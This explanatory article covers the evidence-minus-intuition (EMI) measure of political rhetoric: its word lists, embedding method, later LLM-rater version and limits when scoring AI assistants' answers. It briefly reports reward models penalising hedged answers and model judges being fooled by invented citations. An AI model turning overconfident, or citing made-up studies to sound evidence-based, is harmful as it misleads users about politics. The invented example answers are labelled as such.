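# Evidence-based and intuition-based language in AI assistants' answers about politics

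## Two ways to support a political claim

When asked whether a higher minimum wage leads to job losses, some people support their answer with data and checkable facts, while others appeal to conviction, feeling or common sense. Psychologists and computational social scientists have measured this difference in politicians' speeches and tweets. It also matters for AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, because people now ask them political questions. However, no published study appears to have scored assistants' answers with the main measure researchers use for politicians.

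Suppose that two assistants give the following answers to the minimum-wage question. Both answers are invented.

> Several teams of economists compared neighboring counties on either side of a state border after one state raised its minimum wage. They found little difference in employment. A moderate increase eliminates few jobs.

> Anyone who has run a shop knows that you cannot serve customers without staff. It is common sense, and basic fairness, that people who work hard should earn enough to live on. A moderate increase eliminates few jobs.

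Both answers end in the same claim, but they support it differently. The first uses evidence-based language, which supports a claim with facts, data, analysis or other things outside the speaker. The second uses intuition-based language, which supports a claim with belief, feeling, instinct, personal values or common sense. These definitions follow *Computational analysis of US congressional speeches* (Aroyehun, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), a study of eight million speeches given in Congress between 1879 and 2022. The study treats the two styles as ends of a continuum and places each text on it with an evidence-minus-intuition (EMI) score.

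A text can score as evidence-based without stating any facts, or as intuition-based without naming any feelings. *When Congress moves from evidence to intuition*, a plain-language account of the same study, gives an example of each. In the evidence-based example, a speaker asks whether a certain account is the only basis for valuing property for a fixed rate of return, a question that contains no data. In the intuition-based example, another speaker dismisses an opponent's "howl about the farmers of the country".

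We can decide borderline cases by asking what supports the main claim of a text, as Aroyehun, Lewandowsky and Garcia (2026) do in *Epistemic orientation in parliamentary discourse is associated with deliberative democracy*. They count references to data and institutions, comparisons and causal reasoning as signs of evidence-based language, and anecdotes, moral appeals and statements of conviction without factual reference as signs of intuition-based language. The anecdote about the shopkeeper in the second answer is therefore intuition-based support, even if the shopkeeper would call it experience. Readers could reasonably disagree about how to classify the sentence "if labor costs more, employers will buy less of it", because it contains causal reasoning but no data, and many people who say it would call it common sense.

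### Two ideas of honesty

Part of this research began with the question of why people consider some politicians honest despite their false claims. Fact-checkers counted more than 30,000 false or misleading claims by Donald Trump during his first presidency, yet 75% of Republicans in an NBC poll of April 2018 considered him honest. *When liars are considered honest* (Lewandowsky, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) explains this by distinguishing truth from honesty. Truth depends on whether a statement matches the world, while honesty is a trait of a person that people can judge by more than one standard.

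The psychologists distinguish two standards of honesty. Fact-speaking means trying to convey the actual state of the world, and belief-speaking means sincerely saying what one believes, whether or not it is accurate. A politician who repeats a falsehood about vaccines fails the fact-speaking standard but may still be belief-speaking. *From Alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* (Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2022), an early draft of the group's Twitter study, used "truth-seeking" for what later papers call fact-speaking.

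Lewandowsky and colleagues reproduce two congressional tweets that illustrate these styles. "Our response to COVID-19 must be based on data" is fact-speaking, and "Frankly I don't think they understand how serious this problem is" is belief-speaking. The first tweet counts as fact-speaking because it mentions the need for data, even though it contains none.

The two ideas of honesty correspond closely to the two styles of language when the speaker is a politician, but they fit an assistant less well. Belief-speaking depends on sincerity, and it is unsettled whether a language model has beliefs it could express sincerely or insincerely. Readers can inspect the wording of an answer whether or not the model has beliefs, so evidence-based and intuition-based language are the more useful terms for assistants.

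### Style, truth and political side

Claims in either evidence-based or intuition-based wording can be true or false. An assistant using evidence-based wording can cite a study that does not exist, or cite real ones selectively. The first invented answer, for example, leaves out studies by economists that find job losses after minimum-wage increases. Aroyehun, Simchon and colleagues say they are concerned only with how politicians' rhetoric reflects the pursuit of truth, not with whether individual assertions are true.

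*Tolerance for democratic norm violations increases when sincerity replaces accuracy* (Huttunen and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,537 participants in total. The experiments described a fictitious politician, Mr. Smith, who either always spoke his mind whatever the evidence or always stuck to verifiable facts. Separately, they varied whether he told the truth or lied, for instance by using fabricated data to support a proposed change to parliament. Participants asked to judge honesty by sincerity were more tolerant of politicians breaking democratic norms than participants asked to judge it by accuracy. Participants were also less tolerant when the politician lied than when he told the truth.

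Style and accuracy can still be related in real political speech. Lasser and colleagues compared the wording of tweets by members of Congress with the quality ratings of the news sites the tweets linked to. Among Republicans, a 10% increase in belief-speaking was associated with a drop of 12.8 points in source quality on a 100-point scale. They found no such link among Democrats. The ratings cover whole websites rather than individual claims, so this is indirect evidence about truth. Because the link appeared in only one party, style is a poor guide to accuracy.

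Style also does not reveal which political side an answer favors. An opponent of a higher minimum wage can cite studies of lost teenage jobs, or can say that everybody knows people buy less of something when its price rises. In Congress, the average EMI scores of the two parties have risen and fallen largely together, with a correlation of 0.78, and both have declined since the mid-1970s. The scores still differ, with a median in the 2021–2022 session of −0.435 for Democrats and −0.753 for Republicans. Huttunen and Lewandowsky conclude that political orientation and ideas of truth seem to be correlated and need separate treatment. An assistant's left or right bias and its style would therefore need separate audits.

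### Confident and hedged versions of each style

People confuse style with confidence more easily than with any other property, because some common phrases affect both. "I believe" presents a claim as a belief and weakens it, while "the data prove" appeals to evidence and strengthens the claim. Phrases that strengthen or weaken a claim are called confidence markers, and those that weaken it, such as "perhaps" or "I think", are also called hedges.

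The following table separates the two properties. All four sentences are invented, and all make the same claim about the minimum wage.

| | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence-based** | "The border-county studies clearly show that a moderate increase costs few jobs." | "The border-county studies point to few lost jobs, though other methods give different results." |
| **Intuition-based** | "It is obvious to anyone with common sense that a moderate increase costs few jobs." | "My gut feeling is that a moderate increase costs few jobs, but I could be wrong." |

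"Confident intuitive framing" refers only to the lower left cell, where the speaker supports a claim with conviction or common sense and states it without reservation. The term doesn't cover an assistant that writes "my gut feeling is, but I could be wrong," because the claim is hedged, or one that writes "the studies clearly show," because it appeals to evidence.

Existing measures of style do not separate how a claim is supported from how sure the speaker is. The 2026 parliamentary study represents intuition-based language with fifteen terms, each with a short definition. They include "conviction", defined as a firm and deeply held belief, and "doubt", defined as uncertainty. A passage could therefore score as intuition-based because its speaker was very sure or very unsure.

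The distinction matters for any claim about how training changes assistants. Researchers have found that some reward models, the scoring models used in training, give lower scores to hedged answers. This pressure moves answers from the right column of the table (hedged) to the left (confident). It does not by itself move them from the upper row (evidence) to the lower (intuition), and could just as well make cautious summaries of studies overconfident. To show that training favors confident intuitive framing, a researcher would also have to compare evidence-based and intuition-based answers that are equally confident.

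### How an assistant is made

Readers also can't tell much from an answer's style about how the model computed it. A language model produces "studies show" and "common sense tells us" in the same way, by repeatedly calculating which small pieces of text are likely to come next. An assistant may write "studies show" after a search that found the studies, or because sentences about wages often start that way in its training text. Likewise, the phrase "my gut feeling" is not proof that the model ignored the evidence. To find out where an answer came from, a researcher would need other information, such as a record of the assistant's searches or an experiment on the model's internal workings.

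The wording depends largely on training, which developers carry out in stages. They first train a neural network, called the base model, only to predict text, using an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing. The collection includes both economics papers and campaign speeches, so the base model learns to continue text in either style. It is not yet an assistant, so if someone types in the minimum-wage question, it may answer, or it may continue as if the question were the first line of a newspaper column.

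Developers then tune the base model on suitable answers that people or other models have written to a wide range of questions. This makes the model more likely to reply in the same way. If the political examples cite research and set out several views, the tuned model will tend to do so too.

Preference training usually follows. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The tuned model writes two or more answers to the same question, and people, or models standing in for them, choose the one they prefer. The developers use many of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which takes in a question and an answer and gives higher scores to answers that resemble the preferred ones. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

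This last stage can change an assistant's political style without anyone intending it. If raters see the two invented answers from the start of this section and mostly choose the second because it sounds warmer, the reward model may learn to give higher scores to appeals to fairness and common sense. Training can then extend that preference to political questions that no rater ever saw. The opposite could happen if mentions of research impressed the raters. The reward model usually gives the whole answer a single score, which does not show whether the evidence, confidence, tone or length raised it.

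Developers can also train assistants on mathematics and coding tasks where a program checks the result. Few political questions can be checked this way, so how an assistant supports a claim about the minimum wage probably depends more on the example answers and on what raters liked.

### How many people ask assistants about politics

A minority of people, though not a negligible one, use AI for election information. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll of 2,140 US adults that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research conducted from September 24 to 28, before the midterm elections. Of those polled, 21% said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10% said they had used or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for. AP-NORC describes these users as few.

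*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a lower figure. In a Pew Research Center survey in mid-October, 8% of adults said they were using chatbots for information about the elections. Pew asked only about current use, while AP-NORC included people who only planned to use AI, which probably explains much of the gap. Both figures are likely to understate how often assistants answer political questions, because they leave out people who ask about a topic such as the minimum wage out of general interest.

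According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a report by the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, 71% of the Pew respondents who used chatbots this way were checking the accuracy of things they had heard or read, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for. The group was small, at 427 people, with a margin of error of 5.7 percentage points. Evidence-based language is clearly useful for checking a fact. Choosing a candidate also involves a person's own values, and Lewandowsky and colleagues point out that facts alone often cannot settle a contest between political ideas.

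## Scoring political text with word lists and embeddings

Counting characteristic words, the simplest way to measure a text's style, fails on the first invented answer about the minimum wage. That answer describes economists who compared neighboring counties, but it contains none of the 49 words that Aroyehun and colleagues use to represent evidence-based language. The closest match is "found", but the list has "find".

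The researchers therefore compare meanings instead of matching words. They use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or texts so that similar meanings lie close together. If "economists" and "compared" often appear alongside the same words as "statistics" and "study", their embeddings will be similar, and an answer that uses them can score as evidence-based without containing any listed word. This technique is called distributed dictionary representation. Lasser and colleagues used it in their Twitter study before Aroyehun's team applied it to speeches in Congress.

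### Choosing the words

Both teams began by picking seed words. Those for evidence included "fact", "proof" and "examine", and those for intuition included "believe", "feel" and "common sense".

A program then expanded the lists by adding words whose embeddings were very similar to those of a seed word. It also used colexification networks, which link two words if other languages express both with a single word. Manchu, for example, has one word for "air" and "breath", so the network links them. The researchers deleted duplicates and words that were on both lists, and kept only one form of words such as "investigate" and "investigated".

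Next, for the Twitter study, the researchers asked 50 ordinary people to rate 98 candidate words on two five-point scales, one for each idea of honesty. Participants' ratings matched the researchers' choice for 61 words. Another 24 showed no clear difference between the scales, so the researchers dropped them. They moved the remaining 13 to the opposite list. For instance, they had classed "judge", "ponder" and "claim" as fact-speaking, but participants associated these words with belief-speaking. This left 37 words on each list.

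The ratings also show that the belief-speaking list mixes style with confidence. In Lasser and colleagues' word-by-word results, "certainly", "clearly" and "definitely" dropped out because participants did not associate them with either idea of honesty. But "obviously", "surely" and "of course" stayed on the belief-speaking list, as did hedges such as "probably", "guess" and "suppose".

Aroyehun's team used the same procedure to build new lists of 49 evidence words and 35 intuition words for the Congress study. The table below contains all of them, sorted into groups that are not in the original lists but make them easier to read.

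| List | Group | Words |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | Truth and precision | true, truth, truthful, real, correct, correction, accurate, exact, precise, pinpoint |
| | Facts and records | evidence, evident, proof, fact, data, statistics, information, findings, dossier |
| | Inquiry | study, research, inquiry, investigate, investigation, examine, examination, analyse, analysis, explore, search, find, question, trial, lab |
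| | Science, reasoning and learning | science, scientific, method, logic, logical, reason, expert, knowledge, intelligence, education, learn, read |
| | Other | process, procedure, show |
| **Intuition** | Belief and opinion | believe, belief, opinion, view, viewpoint, point of view, perspective |
| | Feeling and instinct | feeling, gut, instinct, intuition, sense, common sense |
| | Falsehood and distrust | lie, fake, fake news, bogus, phony, propaganda, deceive, deception, mislead, dishonest, dishonesty, wrong, mistaken, distrust, mistrust, suspicion |
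| | Suggestion and doubt | guess, doubt, suggest, suggestion, advice |
| | Other | genuine |

Of the 35 words on the intuition list, 16 are about falsehood or distrust. The belief-speaking list from the Twitter study has no such words. In the Congress study, calling an opponent's figures bogus tends to lower a speaker's score, even if the rest of the speech refutes those figures with data. An assistant that tells a user a viral claim is fake could also get a lower score.

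### Comparing a text with the lists

The researchers in the Congress study created their embeddings by training the program Word2Vec on the speeches. Word2Vec learns to predict a word from its neighbors, or the neighbors from the word, and in the process gives each word a list of 300 numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar numbers. Lasser's team instead used ready-made embeddings from another program, GloVe, trained on a huge collection of web pages.

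The researchers average the embeddings of the 49 evidence words to get one vector, a list of 300 numbers, that represents evidence-based language. They do the same with the 35 intuition words. Because each word list becomes one vector, it does not matter that one list is longer. They also represent each speech as the average of the embeddings of its content words, which leaves out words like "the" and "of".

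They then measure how close the speech is to each style with cosine similarity:

> cos(t, d) = (t · d) / (‖t‖ × ‖d‖)

Here t is the vector of the text and d is the vector of the word list. To calculate t · d, we multiply each number in t by the matching number in d and add up the results. The length of t, written ‖t‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Because we divide by both lengths, the result depends only on the directions of the vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

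For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, and the top of the fraction is 12 + 12 = 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the top is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0.

Averaging word vectors discards word order, so "The data contradicted the senator" and "The senator contradicted the data" have the same average vector and therefore the same score. Language models, which some researchers now use as raters instead, take word order into account.

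### Correcting for length and subtracting

Raw similarities are not yet comparable, partly because longer texts tend to be more similar to both lists. In the Twitter study, a tweet's length correlated at 0.37 with its belief-speaking similarity and at 0.42 with its fact-speaking similarity. Twitter raised its limit from 140 to 280 characters in 2017, so without a correction both styles would have seemed to spread because tweets got longer. Lasser's team predicted each tweet's similarity from its length and subtracted the prediction. For the speeches, Aroyehun's team sorted texts into groups of similar length and subtracted each group's average.

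The two similarities can also vary by different amounts. If evidence similarities were spread widely and intuition similarities narrowly, the evidence side would dominate any comparison. The Congress study therefore standardizes both. After the length correction the average is about zero, so this amounts to dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread across all texts. The EMI score is the difference between the two standardized scores:

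> EMI = z(evidence) − z(intuition)

The following example uses invented numbers for one speech.

| | Evidence | Intuition |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the word list | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Average for speeches of similar length | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Difference from that average | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Standard deviation | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Standardized score (z) | 1.4 | −0.5 |

The EMI score is 1.4 − (−0.5) = 1.9, so this speech leans strongly toward evidence-based language compared with the rest of the collection.

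Standardizing against the rest of the collection can reverse the result that the raw similarities suggest. Suppose another speech of the same length has similarities of 0.58 for evidence and 0.56 for intuition. It is slightly closer to the evidence list, but its standardized scores are 0.6 and 1.5, so its EMI is −0.9. An EMI of zero means that a text has the balance typical of its collection, which need not be an equal mix of the two styles. If researchers standardized speeches in Congress and chatbot answers separately, an EMI of 0.5 would not mean the same thing in both collections.

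Subtraction also loses some information. A speech full of both styles, with standardized scores of 1.5 on each, gets an EMI of zero, and so does a speech with little of either, with scores of −1.5 on each.

### Tweets by members of Congress

The Twitter study, published in final form in 2023, kept the two scores separate. Lasser and colleagues collected 4.5 million tweets that members of Congress posted between 2011 and 2022, excluding retweets and duplicates, and scored the 3.9 million that had more than ten words.

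Fifty people rated 60 tweets as a test of whether the scores agree with human judgment. The tweets were chosen so that 20 had high belief-speaking and low fact-speaking scores, 20 had the reverse pattern, and 20 scored low on both. Most raters considered 27 tweets characteristic of belief-speaking, 21 of fact-speaking, and 12 of neither.

The researchers used the AUC to measure how well the scores agreed with the raters. For belief-speaking, this is the chance that a random tweet the raters called belief-speaking scores higher than a random tweet they did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.824 for belief-speaking and 0.772 for fact-speaking. These figures probably overstate how well the method works on ordinary tweets, which are harder to tell apart than the 60 in the test, because those came from the extremes of the scores.

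In a test on summaries of about 809,000 *New York Times* articles, science articles were the most similar to the fact-speaking list and opinion articles to the belief-speaking list, as the researchers expected. Political news had the lowest similarity to both lists, though they had expected it to fall in between.

Lasser's team also checked whether their scores duplicated an older measure. LIWC, a widely used word-counting program, has an "analytic" score that is meant to capture logical and formal thinking. This score had a correlation of −0.27 with belief-speaking and −0.16 with fact-speaking. Both correlations are weak, so the new scores measure something different. The negative correlation with fact-speaking is more surprising, since one might expect tweets about evidence to sound more analytic. One possible reason is that LIWC's score depends on how formal the writing is, while a tweet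 can demand proof in informal language.

Over the twelve years, both belief-speaking and fact-speaking increased in both parties, especially after the 2016 presidential election. Lasser and colleagues suggest that arguments about fake news may have encouraged both, as accusations prompted corrections. An EMI score alone would not have shown most of this change, because it subtracts one score from the other and both rose.

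Fact-speaking was also linked to members sharing higher-quality news sites, as rated by the company NewsGuard. Among Republicans, a 10% increase in fact-speaking went with a 10.6-point rise in the rating, compared with the 12.8-point drop for belief-speaking. Among Democrats, the rise was only 2.1 points, and belief-speaking showed no link to the rating.

The direction of these links is better established than their size. In the study's regression, the slope for belief-speaking among Republicans is −0.128, with source quality rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An increase of 0.1 in the similarity score therefore predicts a drop in source quality of about 1.3 points out of 100. A drop of 12.8 points would require an increase of 1.0, about the entire range shown in the study's plots. The published "10%" appears to overstate the effect about tenfold, unless it refers to something other than the similarity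 score.

The difference between the parties is also less clear than in the main result. When the researchers replaced NewsGuard's ratings with a list compiled from academic and fact-checking sources, belief-speaking was associated with lower source quality among Democrats too.

The results for Republicans do not depend on a few particular words. Lasser's team repeated the analysis 100 times, each time removing seven random words from the lists. The estimates varied by about 20%, but the links for Republicans never changed direction or lost statistical significance. Embeddings from two other programs gave similar results for Republicans. For Democrats, the small link between fact-speaking and better sources disappeared with one of the two programs.

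### Speeches in Congress since 1879

Aroyehun and colleagues began with 14.2 million speeches. They removed duplicates, garbled scans, speeches of ten words or fewer, and procedural speeches such as announcements of votes, which left 8.4 million speeches from 1879 to 2022. They split long speeches into pieces of about 150 words, scored the pieces and averaged the scores for each two-year session.

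The average EMI score was fairly stable until the 1940s, then rose to a peak of 0.358 in the 1975–76 session, more than two standard deviations above the all-session mean of −0.017. The score has since fallen almost linearly, by about 0.03 per session, to its lowest level on record.

Such a decline could have causes other than a change in how politicians argue. Congress might have moved to topics that people discuss in more emotional language, or the listed words might have changed their meaning since 1879. The researchers tested the topic explanation by giving every topic equal weight in the average, and the trend hardly changed. To test for changes in meaning, they trained separate embeddings on speeches from successive twenty-year periods. The meanings of the listed words were relatively stable, and the trend was again similar.

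For the comparison with human judgment, 156 people rated 592 short texts from every decade and both parties, covering the full range of EMI scores. This is a harder test than the Twitter study's because it includes texts from the middle of the range. Each text received at least five ratings on two seven-point scales, one for evidence-based and one for intuition-based language. Texts that scored high on one scale usually scored low on the other (a correlation of −0.85), which supports treating the styles as two ends of a continuum, at least as readers perceive them.

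The overall AUC was 0.79. In other words, if we pick one text that people considered evidence-based and one that they considered intuition-based, the EMI score puts them in the right order about four times out of five. The results by decade range from 0.60 to 0.94:

| Decades beginning in | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1879 | 0.81 |
| 1889 and 1899 | 0.60 and 0.61 |
| 1909 | 0.82 |
| 1919 | 0.61 |
| 1929 to 1949 | 0.82 to 0.83 |
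| 1959 to 1999 | 0.90 to 0.94 |
| 2009 | 0.83 |
| 2019 | 0.74 |

Each decade has only 40 texts, or 32 for the most recent one, so the individual figures are imprecise, but they still affect how much we should trust different parts of the historical record. The score works best for the second half of the twentieth century, which includes the peak and the first decades of the decline. It was only slightly better than guessing in the decade around 1900, when the study finds one of its two notable early dips, which the researchers connect with the social unrest of the time. The other dip, in 1933–35 during the Great Depression, is more credible because the score has an AUC of 0.83 for that decade.

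An error rate of one pair in five matters less for a session's average than for a single text, because every session has at least 35,000 speeches and random errors mostly cancel out. Systematic errors would still bias the average. If politicians called each other liars more often after 1976, for example, the sixteen words about falsehood and distrust would have lowered the average even if speakers cited just as much data as before.

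Sessions with lower EMI scores also tended to have more polarized voting and fewer major laws, and were followed by higher income inequality. These correlations do not show that style caused any of the changes.

Researchers have since used the approach outside Congress. *When Congress moves from evidence to intuition* mentions a study of citizens' replies to politicians' tweets. *German parties shifted towards intuition-based rhetoric after the far right's parliamentary breakthrough* (2026) uses the procedure with two existing English word lists to score German parties' tweets and parliamentary speeches. Its EMI scores had an AUC of 0.72 against human ratings, somewhat lower than in the Congress study. Both the tweets and the speeches shifted toward intuition over time. At least one of the shifts was very small, at 0.08 standard deviations, and with millions of texts even a difference that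 small is statistically significant.

### What the score leaves out

Speeches at both ends of the scale show that the score depends little on whether a statement is true. The examples with positive scores that Aroyehun and colleagues reproduce include one senator asking another to repeat how a table will be laid out, and another telling a colleague to read a committee's report before criticizing it. The examples with negative scores include a tribute to a former colleague who had died. None of these speakers is making a disputed factual claim. Their words resemble one list more than the other because of the occasion and the subject. The researchers caution that they do not measure truth, and an invented finding gets the same score as a real one reported in the same words.

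Aroyehun and colleagues also caution against treating intuition-based language as a defect. In their view, productive democratic debate balances the two styles. Evidence gives opponents an external basis for settling disagreements, and intuition adds emotion and experience that can be critical for resolving social problems. They worry about debate that relies on intuition alone, because participants can then no longer use data to decide between competing positions. In a debate on the minimum wage, a member who describes how a family lives on seven dollars an hour might lower the session's average EMI score, but would also tell colleagues something that employment statistics leave out.

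## Language models as raters, and the problem of scoring assistants

English word lists can only score English texts, and averaging word vectors ignores word order. In their 2026 parliamentary study, Aroyehun and colleagues addressed both problems with a new version of the EMI score, in which language models also rate each passage. They applied it to 15 million passages of parliamentary speech from 1946 to 2025. More than half come from the US Congress, and the rest from Iceland, Italy, Poland, Turkey and Germany. The researchers count West Germany and unified Germany separately, for a total of seven countries.

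### How the 2026 score works

Half of the score comes from three language models: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and Apertus-8B, which Swiss research institutions developed. All three are small, with seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and anyone can download them. The researchers preferred downloadable models because a downloaded version stays fixed, so others can repeat the ratings, whereas a company can change a model it hosts without announcing it.

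Each model gives a passage two ratings from 0 ("none at all") to 4 ("a great deal"). One is for evidence-based discourse, defined in the prompt as using verifiable facts, data or analysis. The other is for "evidence-free" discourse, which relies on intuition, gut feeling, anecdotes, opinions, personal beliefs or emotional appeal. The researchers tell the models to consider only the language of the passage, to use no outside content, and to return only the two numbers.

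The other half of the score comes from embeddings. A model called mGTE turns the whole passage into a single vector, which, unlike an average of word vectors, can reflect word order. The researchers compare this vector with fifteen terms for each style, each with a short definition. "Examine", for instance, means looking more closely at something to determine its accuracy, quality or condition. The definitions let the researchers translate the terms into the other languages and check that the meaning stayed the same. The groups in this table are not in the original.

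| Style | Group | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | Finding out | explore, inquiry, investigation, examine, research, ascertain |
| | Weighing and reasoning | assess, analyze, deduce, conclude |
| | Arguing and explaining | argue, refute, demonstrate, justify, explain |
| **Intuition** | Belief and opinion | opinion, belief, conviction |
| | Feeling and instinct | intuition, feeling, instinct, common sense |
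| | Falsehood and distrust | wrong, false, fake, dishonest, deception, propaganda, distrust |
| | Uncertainty | doubt |

Most of the evidence terms describe reasoning and inquiry. They no longer include "data", "fact" or "statistics", which were on the word list for the Congress study, although facts and evidence come up in some of the definitions.

Ratings and similarities are on different scales, so the researchers standardize both before averaging them:

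> L = average over the three models of (evidence rating − evidence-free rating)
>
> D = similarity to the evidence terms − similarity to the intuition terms
>
> EMI = [z(L) + z(D)] / 2

Suppose the three models give a passage evidence ratings of 3, 3 and 2, and evidence-free ratings of 1, 0 and 1. The differences are 2, 3 and 1, so L is 2. To get z(L), we subtract the average L of all passages and divide by the standard deviation.

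To check the new score against human judgment, the researchers reused the 592 short texts that people had rated for the Congress study. The new score has an AUC of 0.825 on these texts, compared with 0.791 for the word-list method. This means the new score puts about 17 or 18 out of 100 pairs in the wrong order, while the word-list method puts about 21 in the wrong order. The improvement is statistically significant but modest. All 592 texts are English speeches from Congress, so this test does not show how well the score works in Polish or Turkish, or on text written by an AI.

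In all seven cases, experts tended to give the country's deliberative democracy higher ratings for years with higher average EMI scores, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.59.

Aroyehun and colleagues suggest extending this work to news, social media, and communications from courts and governments. They do not mention AI assistants. A researcher could run the same procedure on assistants' answers, but the results would be hard to interpret.

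### Zero depends on the collection

In this version too, an EMI score of zero means average for the collection. If a researcher standardized ten thousand answers from assistants against one another, the average EMI would be zero whether every answer cited research or every answer appealed to gut feeling.

Such a study could show that one assistant scores higher than another, or that answers about immigration score lower than answers about taxes. But it could not show that assistants as a group favor evidence, because the way the scores are calculated determines that result in advance.

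To describe assistants as a group, a researcher needs a fixed set of comparison texts to supply the average and standard deviation used to score every answer. The result can depend on which texts are chosen. In the Congress study, Aroyehun and colleagues found that both parties' median scores in 2021–2022, the latest session studied, were well below the average over all sessions, which was close to zero. An assistant that scored slightly below zero on that scale would seem intuition-based compared with speeches since 1879, but evidence-based compared with speeches from 2021–2022.

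A member of Congress usually argues for a position, while an assistant often explains a subject to someone who asked about it. "Explain", "assess", "examine" and "analyze" are all evidence terms in the 2026 version, so an explanatory tone could raise an answer's score even if the answer cites nothing. If assistants scored higher than politicians, this difference in genre might be why.

Long answers cause another problem. As in the Congress study, the researchers split long speeches into short passages and scored each separately. If we did the same to an answer that lists its sources at the end, the models would rate the earlier passages without the sources.

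### Hedges, reported views and corrections

We can predict some errors from the published terms and prompt without running the score. The simplest involve hedging. The word lists for the Congress study count "show" as evidence and "suggest" as intuition, so changing "studies show" to "studies suggest" should lower a text's score a little, although both phrases cite studies as support. The 2026 version drops "suggest" but keeps "doubt" as an intuition term, so an assistant could lose points for carefully noting that there is reason to doubt a weak study.

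The older intuition list also includes "advice" and "suggestion". An assistant might naturally use these words when it recommends that a voter check a deadline with the county election office.

The following three answers show how such problems can combine. All three are invented, and the study in the third does not exist. The first is a balanced summary of the debate about raising the minimum wage:

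> Economists hold different views on this. Supporters of an increase believe that full-time work should pay enough to live on, and they doubt that many jobs would disappear. In critics' opinion, small shops would hire fewer teenagers. Studies suggest that the effect depends on the size of the increase.

In the second, the assistant responds to a user who has seen a post claiming that the United States had no national minimum wage until the 1970s:

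> That is wrong, and the quotation in the post is fake. The United States has had a national minimum wage since the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which set it at 25 cents an hour.

The third answers the question about job losses by citing the invented study:

> Research settles this question. A 2023 study by the Ellery Institute examined payroll data from 4,100 restaurants and demonstrated that a moderate increase eliminates no jobs. The analysis compared similar towns on either side of a state border and concluded that lower staff turnover explains the result.

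This table gives the direction in which each method would probably move the score. These are predictions from the published materials, not measurements.

| Answer | Word lists (2025) | Defined terms (2026) | Model ratings (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Balanced summary** | Toward intuition | Toward intuition | Unclear |
| **Correction** | Toward intuition | Toward intuition | Toward evidence |
| **Invented study** | Toward evidence | Toward evidence | Toward evidence |

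The balanced summary contains forms of five words on the older intuition list ("view", "believe", "doubt", "opinion" and "suggest") and only one on the evidence list ("study"). In 2026, "opinion", "belief" and "doubt" still count as intuition. But the assistant is reporting other people's beliefs, not supporting anything with its own, and a reader can check the report by looking up what those people have said. If the user had asked why people support a higher minimum wage, a list of supporters' beliefs would be the factual answer.

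The model ratings are harder to predict. The prompt lists opinions and personal beliefs as signs of evidence-free discourse, without distinguishing a writer's own opinions from those attributed to others. This makes little difference in parliament, where speakers mostly defend their own views. The prompt also instructs the models to assess what supports the main claim, which here is that economists disagree. A model that identifies this claim might treat the reported views as evidence for it, while one that responds to individual phrases might rate the answer as evidence-free. The models are also given only the answer, without the user's question.

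In the correction, "wrong" and "fake" are intuition words in both versions, and the answer contains none of the listed evidence words. The law, date and amount are real and easy to check, so the model ratings should be favorable and offset at least part of the loss. The answer would probably score higher if it gave the same facts without first calling anything wrong or fake. Corrections can also use evidence words, such as "correct" and "correction" on the older list and "refute" in the newer one, so "the correct date is 1938" should score higher than "that date is wrong".

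One of the negatively scored passages that Aroyehun and colleagues reproduce in the parliamentary study is a correction of this kind. A Turkish member of parliament contradicts a colleague by citing a speech the colleague gave on September 23, 1993, and reporting that he called a minister a liar in it. Anyone could check this in the record. But the speaker also says that the colleague's memory may be failing with age, so the negative score may come from the insults as much as from the correction.

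The answer with the invented study shows every sign of evidence-based language that the prompt lists. It mentions data and an institution, makes a comparison, and gives a causal explanation. It also uses forms of six of the fifteen evidence terms: "research", "examine", "demonstrate", "analyze", "conclude" and "explain". The models cannot detect that the study is invented, because their instructions rule out any outside content.

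Letting the models judge accuracy might not solve this. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, gave models pairs of answers to factual questions and added invented citations and scholarly jargon to the incorrect answer in each pair. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer in 78.8% of cases, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in 71.2%, and Google's Gemma 4 26B in 51.0%, which is about chance level. Adding a warning about this bias to the prompt raised the figures to 90.6%, 82.8% and 74.8%.

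Two other studies suggest that citations influence models whether or not the citations are sound. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, found that seven models gave more false or made-up information when a prompt contained a citation, real or invented. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), four model judges became less likely to prefer a response after the researchers tampered with its citations. The drop was 6 to 20 percentage points in three of the four experiments. Citations clearly affect the judges' choices, but the study does not establish how much a citation's validity matters.

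### Moral questions

The prompt for the 2026 score also lists moral appeals among the signs of evidence-free discourse, which fits the definitions of the two styles. But some political questions are mostly about values. When a user asks whether the death penalty is just, a good answer has to set out moral positions, and execution statistics can settle only part of the question. That answer would probably get a high evidence-free rating because of its subject.

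The prompt mentions "moral appeals, or statements of belief or conviction without factual reference", and it is unclear whether "without factual reference" also applies to moral appeals. If it does, an argument that combines an appeal to fairness with data on rents should not count as evidence-free. The three models could interpret the phrase differently.

The label "evidence-free" is also less neutral than "intuition-based". It sounds like a fault, although Aroyehun and colleagues do not regard intuition-based language as one. A model that has learned to treat unsupported statements as bad might therefore rate text partly on its quality.

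### How stable model ratings are

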